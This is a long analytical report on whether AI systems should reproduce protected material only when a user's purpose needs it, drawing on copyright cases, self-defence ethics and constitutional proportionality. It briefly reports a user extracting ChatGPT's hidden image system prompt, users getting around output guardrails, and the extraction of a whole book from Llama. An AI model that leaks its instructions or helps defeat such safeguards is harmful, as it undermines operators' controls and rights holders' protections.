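# Necessity as a Test for When AI Systems May Use Protected Material

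## Protected material and what people ask AI systems to do with it

People regularly ask AI models for song lyrics, pictures of cartoon characters, or stories in the style of a novelist they admire. Many of these requests involve protected material, meaning text, images, music or characters in which someone other than the user holds enforceable rights, usually copyright. The company behind the model has to decide which of these requests the model should carry out, and its decision will also apply to requests that nobody at the company anticipated.

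A need test permits a model to use another person's work only if the user cannot achieve their purpose adequately without it, and only in the amount the purpose requires. The source is the particular work that a request would draw on, and the purpose is what the user is trying to achieve with the output, described without reference to the source. The main alternative is a transformation test, which permits the use if the result has a new purpose, meaning or form.

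### Six requests

Six requests cover most of the ground.

1. **The lyrics.** A user asks for the full lyrics of a recent song. The user gives no reason.
2. **The line of verse.** A student is writing an essay about one line by a living poet and asks the model to quote it. The student wants nothing else from the poem.
3. **The parody.** A user asks for new words to a particular well-known song. The new words are to mock the song itself.
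4. **The satire.** Another user wants a political satire set to that same song. The joke is on a politician, and the song is only the vehicle.
5. **The banner.** A parent asks for a child's birthday banner and describes a famous cartoon character, down to the colours and the clothes. The parent never gives the character's name.
6. **The story.** A user asks for a short story in the manner of a living novelist. The plot and the characters are to be new.

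The parody and the satire use the same tune and could borrow exactly the same amount of it, but only the parody comments on the source. Commenting on the source is called targeting, and a book review does it too.

### What copyright covers

Copyright begins when an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, such as writing or a recording, and requires no registration. The U.S. Copyright Office's guide *What is Copyright?* lists what the owner then controls in the United States: copying the work, adapting it, distributing copies, and performing or displaying it in public. For works created since 1978, this control lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years. A work that employees make for a studio is protected for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner.

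The control covers only expression, such as the words, the lines on the page or the notes. Ideas, facts and methods stay free for everyone, even when the author was the first to think of them. Lawyers call this the idea–expression distinction and often trace it to *Baker v. Selden*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1879. Buccafusco (2025) recounts in *Copyrighting Style* that the plaintiff wanted exclusive rights in a bookkeeping method described in a copyrighted book, and the Court refused because such rights would have required a patent. One of the Court's examples was a treatise on perspective, whose author could stop people from copying it but not from drawing in perspective.

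Sag points out in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* that the same rule appears in TRIPS, the international agreement on intellectual property. He adds that the law encourages readers to take the facts, ideas and artistic techniques they find in a work. So a model takes facts when it summarizes what a news article reported, but takes expression when it reproduces the article's paragraphs.

Names, titles and short phrases also fall outside copyright, though trademark law can protect a name that identifies where a product comes from. Leaving the character's name off the banner doesn't affect the copyright in the drawing, because copyright covers the way the character looks. The line of verse may also be unprotected, since some lines are too short for anyone to claim.

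The distinction is harder to apply to style. In July 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* took the usual view that copyright does not protect artistic style as a separate element of a work. The Office added that output requested "in the style of" an artist can still infringe if it replicates protectible elements of a particular work. Buccafusco thinks the usual view is too simple. By his count, the federal courts that have faced the question are about evenly split, because style is partly technique, which anyone may copy, and partly an author's own choices of diction, line or colour, which look a lot like expression. He proposes that a copier should be liable only for taking both the expressive features and the subject matter. The story in a novelist's manner would probably be allowed on either view, provided the plot, characters and sentences are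 new. A court that treats style as protectible might disagree, so "style is free" is only roughly true of American law.

An exception is a rule that permits a use which the owner could otherwise forbid. The work stays protected, and the next person, with a different use in mind, may get a different answer. The most important American exception is fair use, in section 107 of the Copyright Act. CALI's *Fair Use*, a casebook chapter, reprints the text. Section 107 gives criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples, and directs courts to weigh four factors:

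- the purpose and character of the use
- the nature of the work
- the amount taken
- the effect on the work's market

These examples are not guaranteed to be fair use. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a dispute over a rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court held that a parody, like a book review that quotes, may or may not be fair. The Court also treated parody more generously than satire, which is why an American court may decide the two song requests differently.

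Nobody holds copyright in a public-domain work, so nobody needs an exception to use it. Facts were never under copyright, and copyright in old works has expired. In the United States, works published before 1 January 1931 are currently in the public domain. A model can recite all of *A Tale of Two Cities* without infringing anyone's copyright. A work can be publicly available without being in the public domain, and song lyrics on open websites are usually still under copyright.

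### How a source reaches the output

A source can get into a model's output in three ways, and the user often cannot tell which of them happened.

The model may recall protected material from its training. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, until it predicts its training examples well. The model mostly learns general patterns this way, but a learned pattern can be so specific that it amounts to the training text itself, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* explains. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes two terms that people tend to confuse. Memorisation means that the model's weights hold a piece of training data in some form, while extraction means that the model reproduces that piece in its output. Researchers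 generally want a near-verbatim run of at least 50 tokens (the word fragments that models work with), or about 37 words, before they attribute a match to memorisation rather than chance. Some matches are far longer. In earlier work, Cooper and colleagues extracted the whole of the first Harry Potter book, more than 300 pages, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

The 37 words are a standard of evidence about models, not an allowance for quotation. A finding of memorisation also does not settle whether the output could replace a sale of the original, which Cooper treats as a separate question.

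A German court has already ruled on requests for song lyrics. GEMA, a German collecting society for music, asked ChatGPT for lyrics such as the chorus of "Atemlos", and ChatGPT returned them, sometimes exactly and sometimes slightly altered. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found infringement of the nine songs at issue and held OpenAI, as the operator, liable for the outputs (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The court reasoned that control over an output can pass to a user who provokes it, but that a simple request for lyrics is not provocation. The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and a case tracker's entry for *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

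The user may also supply the source. If a student pastes the poem into the conversation and asks about one line, the model doesn't need to have memorized the poem. Cooper gives the example of a prompt that includes the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and tells a chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot's answer is not evidence of what it was trained on, because it only copied the prompt. Refusing to repeat text the user has just pasted protects very little, but what the user does with a reworked version is a separate question.

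The system may instead fetch the source while it is answering, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes several search queries, a search engine runs them, the system retrieves the full text of the top articles, and Claude uses that text to answer. The source can be an hour old, and the model doesn't need to have been trained on it.

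The EU's Court of Justice has its first generative-AI case of this kind. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, relying on a press publishers' right related to copyright. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), fetching and reusing press articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) identifies two such circumstances, when an answer lets readers skip the article and when scraping gets past a paywall. Facts remain free to use, and the opinion does not bind the judges.

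*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats training as a separate question and advises the court not to answer it in this case, because nothing suggests that Like Company's articles trained Gemini. This report also keeps training separate, since its question of need concerns outputs. Settling the large dispute over whether a developer may train on a work without permission would not settle the six requests. A company with a licence for every word of its training data would still have to decide how its model should handle the lyrics, because the model could find them on the web or a user could paste them in.

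### Where a rule can act

The Copyright Office describes the main ways a company can apply a rule to an AI system. Alignment training is further training that brings the model's behaviour into line with what people want. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the operator gives the model along with the user's message. Filters outside the model intercept requests before they reach it or outputs before they reach the user.

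These places suit different rules. An output filter that compares text with a database of lyrics will catch a song, but it has no information about why the user wanted it, so it would block a scholar and a freeloader alike. A rule that depends on the user's purpose has to be applied by something that can read the whole conversation. In practice, this points to the model itself, which can be given the rule through training or the system prompt.

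The banner request is also hard to filter. A filter for characters' names will miss a description, and a filter for exact copies will miss a new drawing in a new pose. The U.S. Copyright Office quotes Sag's term for the underlying problem, the "Snoopy problem": the more abstractly the law protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it. At least one company seems to have tried to address this by instructing its model. Early in 2024, a user got ChatGPT to print what appeared to be its system prompt for making images. It contained instructions not to name or even describe copyrighted characters, and to rewrite such requests to describe a different character. Under those instructions, the parent would get a banner without the character they asked for.

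All of these methods can fail, and the Office notes that users get around them both by accident and on purpose. Even so, in a lawsuit by the music publisher Concord, the two sides agreed to a court order that requires Anthropic to maintain its guardrails against infringing outputs.

### Lawful, allowed and right

Whether an AI system may use protected material in a particular way can be a question about what the law permits, what a company should let its product do, or what is fair to the people who made the material. These questions often have different answers, and it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

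The law probably permits an AI system to write a story in a novelist's manner. Yet the Authors Guild told the U.S. Copyright Office that people were selling AI imitations of its members' work, and an anonymous artist reported that the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of her style. The Office called such concerns serious but recommended against including style in the new federal right it was proposing, noting that other laws, such as those on unfair competition, might help. OpenAI designed its image generator DALL·E 3 to decline requests for the style of a living artist, even though copyright, on the usual view, permits such imitation.

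The banner is the opposite case. Drawing the character may well infringe, but few parents would think they had wronged anyone by hanging it over the cake. The company has two reasons for caution that the parent lacks. The Munich court held the operator liable for outputs, and a model that draws the character for one parent will draw it for everyone who asks, including people who sell banners.

Szpunar remarks that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of what AI's development brings. A need test might therefore be good company policy even where the law requires less. It might also be poor policy even where courts apply something like it, because a court hears from both sides about a work that already exists, while a model has to decide before the work exists, usually based on a sentence or two from a stranger.

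## What it means for a purpose to need a particular source

To apply a need test, a model has to compare the requested use with the other things it could produce. The comparison has few parts, and writing them as symbols makes it easier to see which ones people can dispute.

### The definition

Let V(s, a; p) be a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal) for how well amount a of source s serves purpose p, and let t be the lowest score that counts as adequate. The source s is a particular work, such as one poem, or no work at all, since a model can sometimes help without drawing on anything. The amount a is how much of the work appears in the output, such as six lines. The purpose p comes after a semicolon because it stays fixed while the model tries different sources and amounts.

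The purpose needs the use if both of these hold:

- V(s, a; p) is at least t.
- Every option that takes less protected material scores below t.

The first condition rules out material that wouldn't help. The second matters more. A public-domain poem contains no protected material, however long it is, so if one is adequate, the purpose doesn't need a protected source. When two uses draw on the same poem, one can count lines to see which takes less protected material, but comparing a verse with a drawing is harder. A policy would have to rely on a rough ranking for such comparisons.

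Suppose that only two short poems, each by a different living poet, would serve a user's purpose, and that either would be enough. If any substitute made a source unnecessary, each poem would make the other unnecessary, and the model could use neither. The definition avoids this result because it counts only substitutes that take less protected material. If the two poems are equally long, the model may use either one.

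### Source, amount and form

The word "necessary" covers three questions: whether the purpose needs this source, how much of it the purpose needs, and whether it needs the exact words or only a paraphrase. The answers can differ for the same purpose. A student reviewing the plot of a novel needs that novel but none of its sentences. A critic who thinks a translator got one word wrong needs the exact wording, but very little of it. An actor preparing a speech for an audition needs that particular speech, in full and word for word.

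Because ideas are not protected, a plain summary usually uses less protected material than a quotation, although a paraphrase that follows the original sentence by sentence may use nearly as much. Under the definition, a summary is another option with its own score.

### A poem in the classroom

A teacher wants to show a class how line breaks create suspense. The teacher has in mind a protected 40-line poem, but a public-domain poem with some good line breaks is also available. The table gives made-up scores for this purpose and for a different one, explaining the protected poem itself. A score of 0.75 is adequate for either purpose.

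| Option | Protected lines taken | Score for showing how line breaks create suspense | Score for explaining the protected poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 lines of the protected poem | 40 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Six lines of the protected poem | 6 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| A prose summary of the protected poem | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| The public-domain poem | 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| A general explanation with no poem | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

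The public-domain poem scores 0.85 for the lesson on line breaks, which is adequate, so the teacher doesn't need the protected poem. Six lines of the protected poem would be slightly better, but that doesn't make them necessary.

The answer changes when the purpose is to explain the protected poem. The public-domain poem drops to 0.05, because reading out one poem doesn't explain another. The summary reaches only 0.45, because it loses the line breaks. Six lines reach 0.85, and assuming no shorter extract reaches 0.75, the purpose needs those six lines. It doesn't need all 40, even though the whole poem would score a little higher.

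The scores for V stand for judgements that a person could defend or attack, such as the judgement that a summary loses the line breaks, and nobody can measure them to two decimal places. The choice of t matters just as much, because a user who sets it high enough can make almost any material necessary. If the teacher sets t at 0.90 for the lesson on line breaks, the public-domain poem fails and the lesson needs six protected lines. At 0.95, it needs the whole protected poem.

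### How strong the need has to be

Under the strict standard used so far, one adequate substitute is enough to defeat the claim that a purpose needs the protected source. A looser standard, reasonable need, also permits the source when every adequate substitute is clearly worse, say by 0.10 or more. The weakest standard, mere usefulness, permits the source whenever it improves the result at all.

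In the lesson on line breaks, the public-domain poem scores only 0.05 below the six protected lines, so the lesson has neither a strict nor a reasonable need for them. Suppose instead that the pupils are ten years old and the public-domain poem is full of Victorian vocabulary, which lowers its score to 0.75. The poem is still just adequate, so there is still no strict need for the protected lines. But it now scores 0.15 below them, which is enough to establish a reasonable need. I suspect most teachers would prefer that result.

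A policy that required a source only to be useful would allow the six lines in every version of this example, and the other 34 lines as well, since 0.95 is better than 0.90. Such a policy would not really test need, because nearly every request would pass. People rarely ask for a source they expect to make the result worse.

International trade law uses something close to reasonable need. Korea required shops to sell imported beef separately from domestic beef, and defended the rule as necessary to stop butchers from passing off foreign beef as Korean. In December 2000 the World Trade Organization's appeals body asked whether a less restrictive means was "reasonably available". It pointed to investigations, fines, record-keeping and ordinary policing, which Korea already used against similar frauds with pork, seafood and restaurant beef. Korea replied that it couldn't afford to police thousands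 of shops around the clock, but the appeals body thought well-targeted checks would be enough. A substitute can therefore count as reasonably available even if it takes some extra effort. The appeals body also noted that Korea's rule had shifted the cost of enforcement onto imported goods and the shops that sold them. A teacher who copies a protected poem to avoid searching for a public-domain one similarly shifts a burden onto the poet, though a far smaller one.

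### Describing the purpose

All of this holds the purpose fixed, but users can describe their purposes however they like, which is the test's main weakness. A user might ask for the full lyrics of a recent song. If the purpose is "to have these lyrics", every other song scores zero by definition, and every copy is necessary. If the purpose is "to enjoy a song", thousands of free songs are adequate, and no copy is ever necessary, even though the user, the song and the output are the same.

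The necessity test can't solve this problem on its own, because it only compares ways of achieving a purpose that someone has already chosen. *Necessity and Other-Defence*, a paper on defending other people from attack, notes that there too, necessity minimises harm in pursuit of a given aim but doesn't determine which aim to pursue.

The description of a purpose can also decide a court case, as it did in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. c. Moriarity* (2015). Four members of the armed forces challenged rules that let military courts try them for ordinary federal crimes. They described the purpose of the rules as dealing with offences that directly affect military discipline, efficiency and morale, and argued that the rules went too far by also covering crimes in civilian settings. The court rejected the challenge, holding that they had described the purpose too narrowly. It asked only whether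 the rules' effects were rationally connected to the purpose, so a broad purpose saved the rules. In a need test, a broad purpose instead permits less copying, because more substitutes can serve it.

One possible fix is to let the description of a purpose say what the output is about, but not include the copying. "To explain how this poem builds suspense" passes because it leaves open whether the explanation quotes 40 lines, six or none. "To have these lyrics" fails because it describes only having the copy, so the model would have to ask or guess what the user wants the lyrics for. Keeping the source's name out of the description would also exclude "to have these lyrics", but it would reduce the poem example to "to explain a poem", which a teacher can do with any poem.

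Sometimes a purpose requires a whole song even when it is described honestly. For example, a man may want to sing at his sister's wedding the song their mother used to sing to them. Another song, or only six lines of this one, would not serve that purpose, so the need test seems to permit copying the whole song.

One reply is that the brother could get the lyrics elsewhere. *Necessity and Other-Defence* considers an attack that one person could stop by inflicting five units of harm and another by inflicting three. On an "agent-centred" view, each person looks only at their own options, so the first may inflict five. The paper defends a "target-centred" view, on which the second person's less harmful option also counts if that person is able and willing to act. By analogy, a model should count a licensed lyrics site as an alternative. The brother would then need the song but not an unlicensed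 copy from the model. The paper adds that a victim who can't know that help is coming may act on the evidence he has. A model often can't tell whether a user has access to a licensed copy, so the analogy doesn't settle every case.

Another repair is to ask what a reasonable third party would accept as adequate. The WTO body did something similar when Korea said it aimed to eliminate beef fraud, which policing alone could never guarantee. The body doubted that this was Korea's real aim, because eliminating fraud entirely would probably require a ban on imports. It took the aim to be a considerable reduction, which ordinary enforcement could achieve. Similarly, a third party could tell the teacher that a lesson on line breaks doesn't have to be perfect. This is a good way to set t, but it works less well for taste and attachment, where a stranger may wrongly think that one wedding song is as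 good as another. The user may also be lying about the wedding, which is a separate problem.

A policy could also require a purpose worth protecting. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that courts reviewing whether a law limits rights too much start by excluding illegitimate ends, such as racial "purity". That removes a few terrible purposes, but enjoying a song is not one of them. To exclude it, a policy would have to rank education above pleasure, or criticism above sentiment, and the ranking would decide most cases before anyone asked whether the purpose needed the source. Requiring a worthy purpose means judging how much the user stands to gain, and that judgement makes more sense alongside one about how much the rights holder stands to lose.

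### Necessity in self-defence

In the ethics of self-defence, these judgements are separate from necessity. Lazar (2012) writes in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* that philosophers generally agree on four conditions for justified self-defence: the defender faces an unjustified threat, there is some reason to prefer the defender's interests to the target's, the force is proportionate to the threat, and the force is necessary to avert it.

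On the simple account of necessity, a defender may not inflict a harm if a smaller one would avert the threat. Someone who can stop a killer by breaking her leg may not shoot her dead. This account has the same structure as the definition of need above, with harm in place of protected material and safety in place of an adequate result.

Lazar argues that the simple account is inadequate. Harms to different people don't count equally, since an injury to a bystander matters more than the same injury to the attacker. A defender can also act only on the available evidence. His shot can still count as necessary if he had no way of knowing that a button hidden under his desk would have raised a barrier. Both points also apply to protected material. The last two lines of a poem may matter more to the poet than ten from the middle, and a model shouldn't fail the test because it missed a public-domain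 poem that no reasonable search would have found.

His objection to thresholds is more damaging. Suppose a defender has a 50% chance of survival if he disarms his attacker, which would break her rib, and a 90% chance if he shoots her dead. A rule that requires the least harmful option with some chance of success would make him disarm her, even if disarming her had only a 10% chance of working. A rule that lets him maximise his chances, as long as the harm is proportionate to the threat, would let him kill her even if disarming her had an 85% chance of working. Changing the rule to allow for "similar" chances only creates a new cut-off with the same problem on either side.

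Lazar therefore compares the options in pairs and asks whether the extra protection one offers justifies its extra harm. If one option inflicts 10 units of harm to avert 10, and another inflicts 15 to avert 14, the second fails because it adds five units of harm to avert only four more.

One objection to the threshold t in the need test is that a small difference in score can decide the outcome. With t at 0.75, a public-domain poem that scores 0.74 has no effect on whether the model may use the protected poem, while one that scores 0.76 rules out its use. Comparing the gain in V with the extra taking would be fairer in such cases, but it would be harder to write down as a policy and would make the model's behavior harder for users to predict. A company could reasonably keep the threshold and accept some bad results near it.

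McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, independently reached a similar view. He starts with the least harmful option and asks whether the benefit of switching to a more harmful one would justify the extra harm. In one of his cases, a victim can either kill her attacker and escape unhurt, or stop him without harming him and suffer a painful bruise. Killing him is unnecessary because it would only spare her a bruise. For the lesson on line breaks, one would start with the public-domain poem and ask whether an improvement of 0.05 justifies taking six lines from a living poet. McMahan concedes that this method faces a powerful objection. Option A may beat B, and B may beat C, without A beating C, because different considerations can matter in each comparison. Eliminating options one at a time could then throw out the best one. He suspects that other methods face the same problem.

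Necessity in Lazar's sense already includes so much weighing that, he argues, necessary harm is also proportionate, provided the defender has at least one proportionate option, such as doing nothing. A separate proportionality condition still matters when the defender has no such option, as in a case Lazar describes. An attacker is about to break the defender's wrist, and the defender is standing on a pressure pad. If he stays there, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he steps off, another dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Stepping off is the less harmful option and so satisfies necessity, but a year in hospital is far too much harm to inflict to prevent a broken wrist.

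A harm can also be proportionate but unnecessary. *Rescue and Necessity* (Joseph and Pummer, 2023) describes a victim who can stop a would-be murderer only with a large grenade that would blow off the murderer's arms and legs. Joseph and Pummer consider this proportionate. If the victim also has a small grenade that would stop the murderer by blowing off only his left arm, using the large one becomes impermissible, though it is no less proportionate than before.

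The need test uses the simple account, so it is even more important to weigh harm against benefit separately. Under the simple account, killing someone would be necessary if it were the only way to avoid a bruise.

The comparison with self-defence has limits. An attacker has usually done something to weaken her claim to protection, while a poet has attacked nobody and is more like the bystander, which suggests being stricter with users than with defenders. But the poet still has the poem after someone quotes it, and may lose no sales. Lazar treats necessity as a limit on harm, so an option that harms nobody doesn't have to satisfy it. By the same reasoning, a quotation that harms nobody shouldn't have to pass a need test, even if the user could have managed without it.

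### Necessity in constitutional law

When a law limits a constitutional right, courts in many countries ask whether the limit is proportionate. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the German legal theorist Robert Alexy divides this review into three steps, the second of which is necessity.

A measure passes the first step, suitability, if it helps at all. Germany once required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting test. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the rule down because shooting skills did not help people practise falconry properly. The need test has a similar requirement, that V must reach t.

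The necessity step is to check whether another measure would work equally well while interfering less with the right. Lawyers often call this the least-restrictive-means test. Germany had banned sweets made of puffed rice, among them Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The court found that a label would protect shoppers just as well, so the ban was unnecessary.

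A gentler measure can also harm a third interest. Alexy says in a note that necessity can't decide such a case and the court has to weigh the interests involved. The teacher would have to do the same if a public-domain poem took nothing from the living poet but contained a racial slur.

The last step is weighing the interests, which Alexy calls proportionality in the narrower sense. The more a measure sets back one interest, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy keeps this step separate because necessity only eliminates avoidable losses. Replacing the ban with a label helped the sweet makers and left shoppers no worse off. Once no such improvement is possible, one side has to lose something, and the necessity step doesn't determine which.

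His main example is a dispute over satire. The magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay the officer 12,000 marks in damages. The Federal Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. It considered "born murderer" a moderate injury at most, because the magazine had given several people similar joke surnames, and it therefore found damages for that phrase disproportionate. It considered "cripple" a serious humiliation. Because that injury was as serious as the interference with free expression, the court let the damages for that word stand.

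Alexy puts such judgements into a formula. For each side, it multiplies together the intensity of the interference, the general importance of the interest and the reliability of the factual assumptions. It then divides one side's product by the other's. Intensity can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). If the other factors are equal, "born murderer" gives 4 ÷ 2 = 2, which favours the magazine, and "cripple" gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1, a stalemate.

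Critics have mostly attacked the weighing. Jürgen Habermas and others call it irrational, and Matthias Jestaedt objects that the formula provides no way to identify or measure the weights that go into it. Alexy replies that each number stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", which people have to support with arguments. His reply seems right, and it applies equally to V, but it means that the formula organises a disagreement without resolving it. Petersen instead argues, in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, that the theory is only partly accurate as a description of what the German court does. His criticism leaves open whether courts ought to weigh in this way.

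The weighing is still necessary when a purpose needs a particular source, even though need looks more like a question of fact. Suppose a user asks for the full text of a novel that came out last week, in order to read it tonight. That purpose needs this particular novel, complete and word for word. The output would replace the book the novelist is trying to sell and save the reader the price of a copy. On Alexy's scale, that might be a serious interference for a light benefit, or 4 against 1, and the model should refuse even though the need is real.

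The teacher's six lines are different, because they are useful to the class and unlikely to lose the poet any readers. Most requests will be less clear than either of these, and a model can't weigh each one as thoroughly as a constitutional court would. Ralf Poscher, another critic of Alexy, suggests that courts could prohibit only gross disproportion. A model might follow a similar rule and, when a purpose needs a source, allow the use unless the harm to the rights holder is plainly much greater than the benefit to the user.

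## How copyright law tests need in parody and quotation

Courts ask whether someone had a good reason to borrow from a particular protected work, and whether they borrowed more than that reason justified. They rarely ask directly whether the person needed the work. The case law is most developed for parody and quotation, where the new work usually relates to the old one.

### Parody, satire and a Roy Orbison song

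In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew wrote to Acuff-Rose, the publisher of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and offered to pay for the right to parody the song. Acuff-Rose refused. The group released its version anyway and had sold nearly a quarter of a million copies by the time Acuff-Rose sued. The parody keeps the original's opening line and bass riff but replaces the beautiful woman with women who are hairy, bald or unfaithful.

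A federal appeals court ruled against 2 Live Crew over its parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", partly because the record was commercial and partly because the group had taken the heart of the song. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice David Souter reasoned that a parody has to mimic its target to make its point, which gives the parodist some claim to use the target's material. Satire "can stand on its own two feet", so a satirist has to justify borrowing at all. If borrowers only want attention, or want to avoid the work of creating something new, their claim to fairness weakens and may disappear.

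The need test explains why Souter treated parody and satire differently. If the purpose is to mock a particular song, every other song is almost useless. If the purpose is to mock a politician, plenty of tunes would do, including "Yankee Doodle", which nobody owns. The parodist's purpose refers to the source, but it isn't circular like the purpose "to have these lyrics", because someone can mock a song using one line of it or the whole chorus.

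Souter wrote in a footnote that when a new work is unlikely to replace the original in the market, it matters less whether the work targets the original, and satire may be fair with a weaker reason for borrowing. A satirist therefore needs a stronger reason the more the borrowing could hurt the rights holder.

Souter also considered how much a parodist may take. The audience has to recognise the target, and the most recognisable part of a song is usually its heart, so he did not consider copying the opening line excessive. How much more a parodist may reasonably take depends on how far the new song is really a parody and how likely it is to replace the original. Souter expressed no opinion on whether 2 Live Crew had repeated the bass riff too often, and sent that question back to the lower courts. The parties settled, so no court decided how much of the riff the parody needed.

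Two later cases about satire had different outcomes. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order blocking publication of *The Cat NOT in the Hat!*, a book that retold the O.J. Simpson murder trial in the style of Dr. Seuss. The court reasoned that the book imitated Seuss without making fun of him. In 2006 the Second Circuit ruled for Jeff Koons, who had copied a pair of legs from Andrea Blanch's fashion photograph in *Allure* and put them in a collage about consumer appetites. Koons could have photographed some legs himself, so he did not strictly need Blanch's photograph. He explained that an image from a real magazine made his comment on magazine culture more authentic, and the court accepted this as a genuine creative reason.

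A user who wants a political satire set to a well-known song falls somewhere between these cases. Under *Campbell*, the tune's catchiness is a poor reason for using it. The user has a much stronger reason if the politician plays that song at every rally, even though the satire still targets the politician rather than the song.

### Warhol's portrait of Prince

Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981 on assignment for *Newsweek*. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use one of her portraits, one time only, as a reference for an illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a purple silkscreen for the magazine and then 15 more works from the same photograph. When Prince died in 2016, *Vanity Fair*'s parent company, Condé Nast, paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of them, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue. Goldsmith received neither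 money nor credit, and she first learned about the other works when she saw that cover.

The foundation sued for a declaration of fair use. It won in the trial court, which thought Warhol had turned a vulnerable, uncomfortable person into an icon, but lost on appeal. The dispute that reached the Supreme Court concerned only the first fair-use factor, the purpose and character of the use, and only the 2016 magazine licence.

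Goldsmith proposed something close to a need test to the Court. According to an analysis on JD Supra, she wanted a use to count as transformative only if the artist had to copy to achieve a separate creative goal. The foundation relied on a passage in *Campbell*, drawn from an earlier theory of transformative use, about adding new expression, meaning or message. The foundation read it to mean that a new message was enough.

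In *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Goldsmith by seven votes to two but didn't adopt her test outright. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, described two senses in which a use can be justified. In the broad sense, a use is justified if it has a distinct purpose, because it then promotes new work without reducing anyone's incentive to create. In the narrower sense, it is justified if copying is "reasonably necessary to achieve the user's new purpose", and Sotomayor gave parody as an example.

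*Putting the Use Back in Fair Use*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the narrower sense matters most when the new work serves much the same purpose as the original or could replace it. In 2016 both pictures could illustrate a magazine story about Prince. The use was also commercial, so the foundation needed a strong, independent reason for copying. The foundation argued that Warhol's image commented on the dehumanizing effects of celebrity. Sotomayor replied that this comment had no critical bearing on Goldsmith's photograph.

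She contrasted the portrait with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans. Warhol used the soup label to comment on consumerism, which is very different from the company's purpose of selling soup. The paintings also target the label, and an invented brand would not have worked because the comment depends on a familiar design. A comment on celebrity, by contrast, doesn't depend on this particular photograph or this particular celebrity. Warhol painted many people from Polaroids he had taken himself, and anyone who wanted Goldsmith's picture could license it, as *Vanity Fair* once had.

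Targeting the original work is therefore one way to show reasonable need. Sotomayor didn't require it for every use. She called justification a matter of degree, and a use with a very different purpose may be fair even if it doesn't target the original.

The ruling covers one use of the image and leaves open whether the image itself is lawful. Justice Neil Gorsuch stressed this in a separate opinion that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, and suggested that the foundation might have a better case if it displayed the picture in a museum. This distinction is hard to apply when an AI model generates an image, because there is usually no way to tell at that point whether the user will hang it on a bedroom wall or sell it to a magazine.

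### Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the majority had described the purpose too broadly. If the purpose is "a portrait of Prince to go with a story about Prince," the two pictures are interchangeable. She argued that magazine editors don't see them that way, and that the editors in this case knew about the photograph and wanted the Warhol. Under the majority's approach, she wrote, "all the creativity in the world could not save" Warhol once he had a commercial purpose.

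She then turned to the history of art and literature. Titian borrowed the pose of Giorgione's sleeping Venus for his *Venus of Urbino*, and Manet borrowed it again for *Olympia*. Francis Bacon turned Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X into a screaming figure. Robert Louis Stevenson admitted taking the parrot in *Treasure Island* from *Robinson Crusoe* and the skeleton from Edgar Allan Poe. Kagan argued that artists routinely build on existing work and that copyright has to leave them room to do so.

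These examples are awkward for a need test. Titian could have used another pose, and Stevenson could certainly have used another bird. A strict test would have barred both borrowings if the earlier works had been under copyright and the borrowed material had been protected expression. Bacon's borrowing is the hardest to rule out, because his title names the Velázquez and his picture is partly about it.

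The examples are weaker than they look, however, because many involve ideas, which copyright has never covered. Stevenson wouldn't have had to pass any test to use the idea of a pirate's parrot. Warhol took more than an idea, because his silkscreen process transferred Goldsmith's photograph, cropped and flattened, onto the canvas.

Sotomayor answered instead that the world will be no poorer if the foundation has to pay Goldsmith a share of what it earns from her work. That is fair for a foundation with $10,000 in hand, since a court that rules against it is mostly telling it to pay her. When a model refuses a request, the user usually can't pay a fee instead and goes without the picture. A policy that copied the majority's standard would therefore burden users more than the standard burdens magazines, unless the company behind the model had already bought licences.

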